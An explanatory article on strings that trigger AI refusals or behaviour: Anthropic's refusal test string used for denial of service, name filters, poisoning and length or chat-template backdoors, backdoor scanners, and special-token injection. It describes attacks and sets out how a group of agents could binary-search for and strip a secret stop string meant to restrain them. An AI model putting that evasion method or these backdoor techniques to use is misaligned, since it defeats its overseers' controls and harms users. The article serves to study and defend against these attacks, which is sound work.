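Anthropic's test string let developers trigger a refusal to check how their programs handled it. It consisted of the prefix ANTHROPIC_MAGIC_STRING_TRIGGER_REFUSAL, an underscore and 64 hexadecimal digits, so nobody would type it by accident. When a classifier cuts off a reply, the user may already have read part of it. At the time, the API sent no message to explain the interruption, so the developer's program had to handle it. Without the test string, developers could test this only by writing a prompt that broke Anthropic's rules. *The Refusal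 String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) compares the string to the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag by design so that people can check their scanner.

Anthropic also documented a string for testing how programs handle redacted reasoning. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, says it is as dependable as the refusal string. However, Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, could not get it to work reliably in limited tests on several models.

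The refusal string became a tool for denial of service (making a service unavailable) because it worked anywhere in the prompt, and a stranger could put it in a support ticket, log file or web page that the model would read. A chat program normally sends the whole conversation with every request, so the refusals continued until someone removed the message containing the string or cleared the context.

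The most detailed account of such an attack comes from the blog of an AI agent, tom, which runs on Claude. In March 2026, someone put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page with a comment about testing "the claude killswitch". A scheduled task fetched the page regularly, and each fetch ended the session. According to the blog, finding the cause took twelve hours. The logs first showed a series of policy violations, which suggested the agent's own conduct was at fault, so the first attempted fix was to remove its Wikipedia task. That didn't help, probably because the string was still in the saved context from earlier runs. The agent's operator eventually cleared the context and added code that replaces the string before it reaches the model.

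An AI system wrote this account, so its details deserve some caution. But the silent failure is consistent with Anthropic's documentation. The API returns a refusal as a successful response, with HTTP status code 200, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it. In batch jobs, the API also lists refused requests as succeeded.

Olejnik considers how the string could help someone avoid scrutiny. A company might use a model to assess documents or source code, and choose which checks to run based on the model's first reply. If the string is in a footer or a code comment, the model call ends before any check starts. A program that treats this as a normal ending may then record the document as assessed. Olejnik recommends marking the assessment as incomplete and retrying without a language model. Frichette points out that a customer could also use the string to disable a compliance bot in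 their own sessions, and that anyone could use it to find out whether a product runs on Claude.

Malware analysis is an obvious target because analysts increasingly give suspicious files to a model. Frichette lists a piece on "vibe reversing" malware among sightings of the technique in the wild. The listing is evidence that someone tried the technique, but not that it stopped any analysis.

Website owners used the string more openly. The blogger Aphyr, annoyed by spam from language models, added it to every page of a blog. When asked about a test page, Claude's app paused the chat and reported that the safety filters of Sonnet 4.5, the model in use, had flagged it. Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching it again, so a newly added string took time to have an effect. The string also worked only inside HTML tags for computer code, not in page headers or ordinary paragraphs.

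Aphyr doesn't explain the second complication, but the fetching software may convert web pages to a simpler text format and change the underscores in ordinary paragraphs, because formats such as Markdown use underscores for italics. Code normally passes through such a conversion unchanged, so an exact match would succeed only on the code version.

One of Aphyr's readers predicted that Anthropic would notice the string and remove it from its documentation within about two days. It took longer, but according to Frichette, Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, so the string no longer worked. The documentation page no longer mentions it. The patch also ended the protection that website owners had hoped for. They could not prevent this because the string had only ever worked through Anthropic's service.

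Anthropic now advises developers to retry a refused request on another Claude model. This can help when a classifier raises a false alarm, since another model may have different safeguards. It would have done little against a string that stopped every model. The best defence against such a string was to filter it out of web pages and tool results before building the prompt.

### Google's dummy thought signatures

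Google has two fixed strings that make its service skip a check related to function calls, rather than stop a reply. Function calls are tool calls that the developer's own program carries out.

The model's reasoning pauses while the developer's program runs the function. The API therefore returns the call with a thought signature, which Google's *Thought signatures* describes as an encrypted representation of the model's internal thought process. The developer sends the signature back with the function's result. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* compares it to a saved game from which the model can resume its reasoning. Without the signature, the model has the call and the result but not the reasoning that led to the call.

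In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to check a flight and book a taxi two hours before it if the flight is delayed. The exchange involves three requests:

1. The developer sends the user's message. The model replies with a call to the flight function and signature A.
2. The developer sends everything so far, including signature A, with the result that the flight will leave late, at noon. The model calls the taxi function for 10 a.m. and adds signature B.
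3. The developer sends the whole history again with both signatures and the taxi confirmation. The model writes its answer to the user.

For the Gemini 3 models that enforce this check, the API returns error 400 if signature A or B is missing. The API checks only the current turn, which starts with the latest ordinary message from the user. If the model makes several calls at once, only the first has a signature. Text replies can also have signatures. The API accepts the history without them, but leaving them out may reduce quality.

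Some function calls have no real signature. A developer may switch to Gemini in the middle of a task that another company's model began, or may insert a function call that their own program made without using a model. In these cases, Google lets developers put either "context_engineering_is_the_way_to_go" or "skip_thought_signature_validator" in the signature field, and the API then accepts the call without validating its signature.

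The dummy signature removes an error, but it can't restore the missing reasoning. Google Cloud, which lists only the second string, calls it a last resort that will make the model perform worse. Google describes no effect on other checks. For example, when the model makes several calls at once, developers still have to put all the calls before all the results. Nothing suggests that the dummies switch off safety filters.

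Unlike Anthropic's test string, a dummy signature has its own field in the request. If a web page contains the dummy signature, it would normally enter the conversation as part of a function's result, where it is just text. To use it, an attacker would have to control the developer's program, and could then rewrite the conversation history anyway. Anthropic could have protected its test string by accepting it only in a separate field. The reader who predicted on Aphyr's blog that the test string would be removed suggested something similar.

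### Names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off with an error message and ended the chat whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Others soon found more names with the same effect, and Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

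The error on "David Mayer" probably came from the service around the model. Ars Technica found that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API or in its Playground, a site for developers. OpenAI then lifted the block on "David Mayer" within days, which is hard to do by retraining a model but easy to do by editing a list. Some people suspected the model, including a reader in the discussion *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* who thought the problem looked related to glitch tokens, the poorly trained vocabulary entries that models often can't repeat. But a glitch token would probably have caused problems in the API and Playground too.

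The filter seems to have checked ChatGPT's output. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that including the name anywhere in a prompt would end the chat, which a filter on the input could also explain. However, Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, got the same result with an image that contained the name in faint, barely legible letters. A text filter on the input would have had nothing to match in the image, so the filter probably caught the name when the model wrote it in its reply.

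OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer". A second statement, which Mind Matters quotes from another news report, attributed the flag to internal privacy tools. OpenAI didn't explain why the other names triggered the error, and The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several still did after the fix.

The name with the best explanation is that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed it. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica noticed in mid-2023 that ChatGPT stopped at his name. Turley, a law professor, had also written about ChatGPT's false claims about him, though he said OpenAI never contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had explained online how to ask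 OpenAI to delete personal data.

Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* objected that Ars Technica claimed to know more than it did. Zittrain, a Harvard professor, had made no complaint and had no idea why he was on the list, and nobody could explain Faber's presence. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that the filter's origin and purpose were known and that OpenAI had not disputed them. Hood's case makes the filter's purpose fairly clear, but not why OpenAI added each of the other names. Ars Technica also tried the name of another man who had sued OpenAI for defamation, and ChatGPT handled it normally, so a lawsuit didn't automatically lead to a block.

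Blocking a name affects everyone who shares it. A teacher with a student called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Websites could also exploit the block, as they could Anthropic's string, by adding one of the names to a page to stop ChatGPT from processing it.

### Company names in Gemini Pro

The GDELT Project, which analyses news coverage from around the world, ran into a similar block in 2023. Its requests to Google's Gemini Pro began to fail when GDELT moved to news about AI. The API returned the finish reason "OTHER", and all four safety ratings were "negligible". GDELT concluded that Gemini Pro stopped whenever "OpenAI" or "GPT" appeared in the prompt or the reply. Two older Google models, Bison and Unicorn, handled both terms without an error.

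Some of the test results look like simple string matching. A question about GPT failed, but the same question about GPX, a file format for GPS data, got an answer. Gemini Pro's description of Anthropic's Claude broke off after the words "similar to", where a comparison with an OpenAI model would be natural. At a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random, Gemini Pro finished the description without mentioning OpenAI.

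Other tests don't fit so well. GDELT removed "OpenAI" and "ChatGPT" from a sentence about the company's fundraising but left in the name of its chief executive, Sam Altman. The request failed even with the name misspelled as "Samd Altmand", and succeeded only when GDELT changed it to "John Smith". GDELT took this as proof that Altman's name was also forbidden, but a list of exact strings is unlikely to include that misspelling. More likely, the model recognised the story and began to write "OpenAI" in its summary, where a filter caught it.

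One of GDELT's own results supports this reading. When GDELT asked Gemini Pro to introduce itself and talk about GPT, with a limit of 2,000 tokens, it received a complete reply that never mentioned GPT. A filter that blocked the string "GPT" in prompts should have stopped this request. A filter on the output explains both this reply and the ones that broke off, although a classifier that detects talk about competitors could also explain many of the failures. Replies about Microsoft and Baidu broke off too, as did some about Meta and Cohere, but those about Anthropic usually didn't.

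Developers have a harder time working around a filter on the output than one on the prompt, because the model can generate a blocked word that the prompt doesn't contain. GDELT asked Gemini Pro about the most accurate language model without naming any company, and the request failed as soon as the model began to list examples.

### GitHub Copilot's hashed words

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, had a list of forbidden words from early on. GitHub distributed the list with the software that runs in the programmer's editor, so anyone could find it, but the words were stored as hashes. A hash is a number computed from a word, and it is meant to be hard to turn back into the word. The software can hash each word it encounters and look for the result in the list, so the list doesn't have to show the words themselves.

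Dolan-Gavitt (2021), in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*, published code for recovering them with John the Ripper, a program that normally cracks passwords. The code shows how simple the hash was. It starts from a fixed number, $t_0 = 352960512$, and updates it for each character of the word:

$$t_k = (33\, t_{k-1} \bmod 2^{32}) \oplus c_k$$

Here $c_k$ is the character's numeric code, and $\oplus$ compares two numbers bit by bit, giving a 1 wherever they differ. The letter "a" (code 97) produces 3,057,762,401.

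A computer can find words on the list without reversing the calculation, by hashing every word in a dictionary and checking which results match. The function is very fast, and because it uses no salt (a random value that would make an attacker work on each entry separately), each guess can be checked against the whole list at once.

Different strings can produce the same hash. For example, "aa" and "bB" both give 2,121,911,520. The hash function has only about 4.3 billion possible results, while there are about 8 billion strings of seven lower-case letters. A match therefore doesn't prove that the cracker has found the right word. A person has to choose the candidate that looks like something a company would want to block, which is easier for a slur than for a fragment or an abbreviation.

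The blocking continued after the words were recovered. In the GitHub discussion *Copilot stops working on gender*, users complained that suggestions stopped in files containing words such as "gender" or "sex". One worked in fashion, where both are ordinary database fields. Another reported the behavior as a bug because GitHub had not documented it, and a later reply said it was still happening. Others found that Copilot would not complete a variable name containing "man", and that its autocomplete failed on "gender" while its chat did not. A filter around autocomplete would explain the difference, but the two products may also have used different models. The complaints don't show whether GitHub still used the list from 2021.

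### Alarming text instead of a fixed string

An attacker can make a model refuse without using an exact string. In June 2026, Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* described JavaScript spyware that opened with forbidden text in a code comment, followed by the disguised malicious code. JavaScript ignores comments, so the text had no effect on the program. The comment seems to have been aimed at AI tools that pass the beginning of a file to a language model without clearly marking it as untrusted data. Such a tool might refuse to continue, become confused, or reach a verdict before it got to the malicious code.

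Alarming text is a less predictable trigger than Anthropic's test string. Whether it causes a refusal depends on the model, the vendor's policy and the surrounding text, as Olejnik notes of safety keywords in general. But it isn't tied to one vendor. Anthropic could disable its string with a patch, but no vendor can ignore every disturbing passage without weakening its safeguards. Better classifiers might distinguish a request for something dangerous from a file that merely mentions it, though an attacker can keep rewriting the text.

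The spyware's header also had no effect on older scanning methods, which search for known patterns, measure how random a file looks or watch what a program does. A refusal is therefore mostly a problem for tools that rely on a language model alone. A tool can also treat a refusal as a warning, since ordinary code rarely begins with text that makes a model refuse.

### Stop strings for AI agents

A proposal from 2026 would use stop strings to restrain AI agents. A developer would train a model to produce its end-of-sequence token whenever a secret string appeared anywhere in its context. The developer would put the string in files that no agent should open, such as those with passwords or the network settings of the computer it runs on. An agent that read one of these files would stop. The software running the agent could not simply tell it to continue, because the string would still be in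 its context.

The most direct objection is that a filter outside the model could do the same by simply matching the string, without any training. The proposal's defenders answer that agents increasingly edit the software that runs them, so a misbehaving agent could delete the filter. Training the reaction into the weights would make the string a learned trigger, and the reaction would also survive if someone ran a copy of the model elsewhere. A developer could use both. But training adds little if the filter runs on a server that the agent can't reach.

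An agent that suspected a stop string could also avoid reading it by first using an ordinary program to replace suspicious text, or by having another model read the file. The proposal therefore requires a string that looks unremarkable, unlike Anthropic's, whose prefix showed its function. The string should also be absent from anything the model can look up, which is hard to guarantee if the model has access to its developer's files.

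A group of agents could find the string by experiment. Suppose one agent stops while reading a file of 1,024 lines. A second agent then reads only the first half. If it stops too, the string is in that half; otherwise, it is in the other half. Ten such steps narrow the search to a single line, and on average only five of the ten agents would stop. The group could then filter the string out everywhere. Using several different strings would slow the search but probably not prevent it.

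This objection has become more serious since July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents cooperated in a break-in at Hugging Face. Supporters doubt that such a group would guess the cause so easily, because at first it would notice only that some agents never came back. They expect stop strings to work against present systems and to become less reliable as models improve. That seems plausible for a single agent that isn't looking for stop strings, but supporters have only argued for it and haven't tested it on a large group of agents.

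If the stop string leaked, malware authors could put it in their files to prevent AI tools from examining them, which was also a problem with Anthropic's string. The proposal's supporters would keep the string secret. They would also have the software report a special stop reason, so that a person scanning for malware would notice and could remove the string or use another model. The developer would have to replace a leaked string, and that would take more training if the model had been trained to react to it.

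## Phrases that act as triggers because of training

A phrase can change a model's behaviour even if the tokenizer and every filter treat it as ordinary text. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each token in an example more probable, given the tokens before it. If examples containing a certain phrase continue in German, while similar examples without it continue in English, the phrase best predicts which language comes next, so training strengthens its influence on the output.

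Ideally, the result is a rule with two branches. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write it like this for a trigger $T$, an input $x$ and an output $y$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \text{ occurs in } x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$p_b$ is the model's baseline behaviour and $p_t$ is the behaviour tied to the trigger. Real models only approximate the rule, because no part of the weights compares strings exactly. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger but did not control the language. Removing other features suppressed the switch, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger.

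Developers train some triggers into a model on purpose and document them. Others seem to be side effects of training for something else. An attacker can also plant a trigger by tampering with the training data.

### Reasoning switches written as text

Qwen3's typed commands, /think and /no_think, are intended triggers. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen started with a model that already reasoned before answering and fine-tuned it on examples with and without reasoning. It added /think to the user or system message in examples with reasoning, and /no_think in examples without it. It left the command out of some reasoning examples so that the model would reason by default.

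Only the two flagship models went through this stage. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes from the flagships. Training on one model's output can therefore pass a learned trigger to another model.

Nvidia's models use similar switches. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes one in the system prompt, either "detailed thinking on" or "detailed thinking off". The later *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) puts /think or /no_think in the user's messages, so users can change modes mid-conversation. Its developers found in early experiments that these commands switched modes more reliably than Qwen3's other method, an empty reasoning block that the template adds.

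A document that contains /no_think could probably turn off Qwen3's reasoning by accident, because Qwen3's template puts tool results in a user turn, where the command also appeared in training. A web page that explains the command might therefore make the model skip its reasoning and give the user a worse answer. Llama-Nemotron's phrase should be less likely to take effect from a document because training placed it in the system prompt, but nothing outside the model checks where it appears. The training formats suggest these risks, but how often a stray command takes effect would have to be measured for each model.

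Newer releases mostly control reasoning through a setting that text in a document can't change. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) lists the parameters that several hosted services use for this, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a similar flag for an open-weight family. The documentation of ms-swift, a toolkit for training and running models, shows how to turn off reasoning in Qwen3.5 with an argument to the template.

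| Model or service | How to control reasoning |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | template argument, or /think and /no_think in a message |
| Llama-Nemotron | phrase in the system prompt |
| Nemotron-Cascade | /think and /no_think in user messages |
| Qwen3.5 | template argument |
| Apertus 1.5 | template flag, set with each request |
| Anthropic API | token budget, later an effort level |
| OpenAI API | effort level |
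| Google API | thinking level |

The template argument doesn't prove that Qwen3.5 ignores the old commands. They could still work if its training data contained them.

For open-weight models, the thinking setting often becomes part of the prompt. The template for Qwen3.8-27B adds a line that sets the reasoning effort, and Gemma 4's adds a thinking flag. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested such models with the thinking prompt but an empty thought, so they had to answer at once. They were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate on images and video than with thinking off. The models generated no reasoning in either case, so the added text evidently affected the answers by itself.

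*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that open models still produced words typical of reflection in no-think mode. On hosted services, even the lowest setting may allow a little reasoning, as Google's "minimal" level does for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

### Political words and insecure code in DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented candidate for an accidental trigger is in DeepSeek-R1, a released model. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when its system prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China.

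CrowdStrike, a US security company, wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security-related categories. It combined each task with 121 versions of the system prompt, which described the customer as, for example, a financial institution based in Taiwan. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike sent each prompt five times, so each model received 30,250 prompts. It ran DeepSeek's full 671-billion-parameter model from the published weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not have affected the results.

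Without any added description, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. That is a relative increase of about 43%, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, were also associated with significantly less secure code.

In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 a prompt that contained several of these triggers and asked for a complete web app. The model built a working site with a sign-up form and an admin panel, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. Every time the test was repeated, the site had severe flaws, and 35% of the sites stored passwords with weak protection or none. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

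Some of the difference in the main test could be luck. Each version of the system prompt produced 250 replies, so 27.2% corresponds to 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than the baseline. If the replies were independent, chance would produce a gap this large in roughly 3% of comparisons, or three or four times in 120. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant results for several descriptions but doesn't mention correcting for the number of comparisons. Luck is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the words that stood out belong to one recognisable group and a smaller model trained on R1's output showed the same biases, often more strongly.

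The scoring is another weak point. A language model judged the code, and it identified vulnerable programs with 91% accuracy in a sample of 85 that a person also scored. Random mistakes would make a real gap look smaller, but if political words in the code affected the scoring, they could create a false gap. CrowdStrike doesn't report the judge's accuracy separately for replies containing such words.

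DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted them. It often planned the program in detail during its reasoning before giving a one-line refusal. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must have come from the model's weights.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained its models to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that R1 learned to associate certain groups with something negative. The association might then have spread to coding. This would be an example of what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour leads it to behave harmfully in unrelated situations. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause. A proper test would compare versions of the model from before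 and after the political training, which only DeepSeek can do.

Unlike /no_think, these words only change how likely a behavior is. Most of the programs written for Tibet were still secure, so a developer couldn't detect the effect from one reply.

### Planting a trigger in the training data

As of December 2026, no planted trigger appears to have been publicly confirmed in a major vendor's released model. The evidence that planting works comes from models that researchers poisoned themselves, by adding harmful examples to the training data. The hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off is called a backdoor.

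Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that a small, nearly constant number of documents was enough. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

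Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

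The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training, but it failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them.

A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't contradict the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the dilution.

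The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public API. They tested their own fine-tuned copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the result doesn't mean that OpenAI's released version had a backdoor.

Vendors train their models much further after the initial stage, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor would survive that, so their study doesn't show that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial chatbot. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the language to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might need more examples. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work by Anthropic in which standard safety training failed to remove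 backdoors that researchers had added by fine-tuning.

A planted trigger can have physical effects if a model controls a machine. *AI Robots Fall Prey to Trigger Words* (gHale, 2026) describes a demonstration at Binghamton University in which a mobile robot simulated cutting a plastic apple. When the instruction contained a planted trigger word, the compromised model redirected the robot to a replica hand. The team also built a defence that doesn't require knowing the trigger, because it checks only whether each step of the robot's plan is dangerous.

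### Input length as a trigger

A backdoor can be triggered by the length of an input instead of a string. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave when the input reached a certain length, whatever its content. This works because the order of tokens matters, so a language model receives information about their positions as well as their ids. It can learn to recognise a long input from those positions.

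In the basic experiment, a model sorted news articles by subject, and the attack aimed to make it choose one particular subject for every article of the right length. The attack worked at least 96% of the time on models from four families, with little loss of accuracy on other articles. With only 90 poisoned examples, it still worked about 91% of the time on average.

Wen and colleagues then showed that the model was reacting to the distances between tokens. They took articles of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the threshold of 90, and changed only the position numbers. Adding the same amount to every number had no effect, and the model chose the target subject 24.2% of the time, which was how often that subject occurred. Doubling the gaps between the numbers raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%.

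Ordinary training data helps defend against length triggers, unlike rare strings, because it contains many long inputs with correct answers, which contradict the poisoned examples. When the researchers added 100 such inputs, the success rate fell to 78% for a trigger set to an exact length, but stayed at 95% for one that covered every length above a threshold.

In another experiment, the backdoor made a model reveal its system prompt, including prompts it had never seen in training. Further fine-tuning on an unrelated task reduced the success rate to about 40% but didn't remove the backdoor. A third version activated as a conversation grew longer, so no user had to type anything suspicious. It tried to email the conversation to an outsider in 1% of trials below 500 tokens, and did so correctly in 24 of 32 trials at 700 tokens or more.

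A defence that deletes unusual words barely helped, since there was no unusual word to delete. A defender who suspects a length trigger could ask similar questions at different lengths and look for a sudden change in the answers. Wen and colleagues used only open-weight models in their experiments and did not test any deployed commercial system.

### Backdoors in the chat template

An attacker can also put a backdoor in the chat template without changing the weights. Many templates are small programs that run each time a user sends a message. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added a few lines that search the latest user message for a phrase. If the phrase is there, the template inserts a hidden instruction into the system message; otherwise, it produces the same prompt as the original template.

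The template matches the phrase exactly, much as a filter would, and the model then follows what looks like an instruction from the developer, so the phrase isn't strictly a learned trigger. Retraining the model would be a poor remedy, because developers want models to follow their instructions. Replacing the template removes the backdoor completely.

The attack suits open-weight models because many users download them as GGUF files, which pack the weights, tokenizer and template together. Volunteers, rather than the original vendor, often produce these files. Fogel and colleagues tested the attack on eighteen models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. One trigger, a polite request for a precise answer, activated a hidden instruction to introduce subtle errors. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. The trigger alone and the altered template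 alone each had almost no effect.

With a different instruction, the models included the attacker's web address in 90% of replies on average when it was visible, 81% when it was hidden in a comment, and 67% when it was encoded. The researchers repeated their tests on three of the models in four serving programs (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), and success rates changed by less than 5% on average. Changing the program gives no protection because all four run the template before the model.

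The same method worked on AI agents. On a benchmark of tasks such as banking and travel booking, two models carried out the attacker's goal in 61% and 69% of cases, and a third did so in 19%. A defence that marks untrusted data made no measurable difference, because the instruction arrived in the system message.

Fogel and colleagues also uploaded altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The site's automatic security scans did not flag the models. The scans check for malware and unsafe code, while the altered template uses only normal template functions. This is a gap in the scans, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used such a template in a real attack. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, had committed to a fix when the researchers published.

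Users can compare a downloaded template with the original vendor's version, but a difference doesn't prove an attack because many companies customise their templates. A platform could flag templates that both test the user's words and add a new system instruction, although an attacker could disguise both. Checking templates by hand may be practical, because the more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates.

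### Searching for planted triggers

A trigger in the weights is much harder to find, because nobody can read it there and there are too many possible strings to try. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that narrows the search by getting the model to repeat its poisoned training data.

The scanner first gives the model the part of the chat template that comes just before a user's message, which includes control tokens, and lets the model continue. In the poisoned training examples, the trigger came at that point, so a poisoned model often writes out the trigger along with the rest of an example. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its next token, then collects strings that appear repeatedly in the results.

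It next adds each candidate string $x$ to a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score, averaged over the prompts:

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x)$$

A low score suggests that the candidate may be a trigger. The first term is low when the model pays little attention to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, which suggests that it handles the candidate separately. The second is low when the reply becomes less random, and the third when the model's normal reply becomes unlikely. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ depend on the kind of backdoor, with randomness counting most for a backdoor that always produces the same sentence.

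Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates. It reports a backdoor if one of them makes the replies to unrelated questions much more alike, or at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

| Models scanned | Result |
|---|---|
| 41 with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence | 36 detected (88%) |
| 6 with a backdoor that produces insecure code | 5 detected |
| 13 without a backdoor | no false alarms |

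Bullwinkel and colleagues had poisoned 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves. The other two were ready-made examples from Hugging Face with the same fixed-sentence backdoor. The scanner therefore worked on known test cases, but the results don't show it finding an unknown backdoor in a vendor's model. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 20%, all thirteen would still pass about one time in 18. On a platform with hundreds of thousands of models, that rate could produce tens of thousands of false alarms.

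Many learned triggers are imprecise, so the scanner often doesn't have to recover the whole planted string. In one small model, a single vertical bar from the string set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted one could activate backdoors. But in the language-switching experiment by Souly and colleagues, strings that merely resembled the trigger rarely worked, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore such strings.

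Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limitations. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through an API. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and it may miss triggers that developers insert to fingerprint their model. It would presumably also miss a length trigger, which has no string to recover, and a backdoor in the template, which leaves the weights clean.

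Triggers defined by meaning are also hard to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting and didn't run the full scanner, but it suggests that a model may rarely repeat a trigger that has no fixed wording. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the situation that triggers it. Their methods recovered the trigger in simple models but failed in more realistic ones.

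Defenders can also watch for the backdoor's activation without looking for the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews work with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In deliberately backdoored models, the best probes ranked a case of imminent misbehaviour above a normal case more than 99% of the time, and some needed no examples of the trigger. A probe can also run while the model is in use, so it could catch a backdoor that a scan had missed. The results come from only a few model families, and an attacker who knew about the probe could train the backdoor to avoid it.

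## How serving software encodes user text, and where it fails

Suppose someone asks a Qwen3 model what im_start does and pastes the marker's full twelve-character text into the question. In the usual arrangement, the message reaches the model in four steps:

1. The user's app sends the message to the server with the role "user". At this point the marker is just twelve characters in a longer string.
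2. The chat template adds its own markers. The result is a single string with three copies of the start-of-turn marker, two from the template and one from the user.
3. The tokenizer searches this string for the entries in its table of added tokens, which pairs each control token's text with its id. It cuts the string at every match and writes 151644 in all three places.
4. Byte-pair encoding converts the remaining pieces to ordinary ids.

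The user's copy becomes a reserved id at step 3, so the model receives a sequence in which a new turn seems to begin mid-question.

The software has to encode the user's message separately from the template, or change the characters of any marker in the message before encoding. Turning off the control-token table for the whole string wouldn't help, because the template's own markers would also become ordinary text.

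### Defaults and options

Libraries differ in what they do with a marker's text inside a message:

| Software | Default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| tiktoken (OpenAI) | stops with an error | ordinary text or reserved id, by option |
| harmony (OpenAI) | writes the format's markers as ids | none needed for the format's own markers |
| Mistral AI's library | ordinary text | none needed |
| Meta's reference code for Llama 3 | ordinary text | reserved id, by option |
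| Hugging Face tokenizers | reserved id | ordinary text for some markers, with split_special_tokens |
| llama.cpp | depends on the calling program | the parse_special argument |
| vLLM 0.11.0 | reserved id | separate encoding before the request |

OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, has the most cautious default. According to a comment in its source code, in a copy hosted by GeneNetwork, special tokens can "trick a model into doing something we don't want it to do", so the library raises an error by default when it finds one in a text. The examples in a newer copy, hosted by Gemfury, show this error and two alternatives for GPT-2's end-of-document marker. If the developer allows special tokens, the marker becomes the single id 50256. If the developer turns off the check without allowing special tokens, the marker becomes seven ordinary tokens: a bracket, a bar, "end", "of", "text", a bar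 and a bracket.

The error stops users from forging the marker, but it also blocks harmless questions about it. A service that keeps the default has to catch the error and decide what to do with the message.

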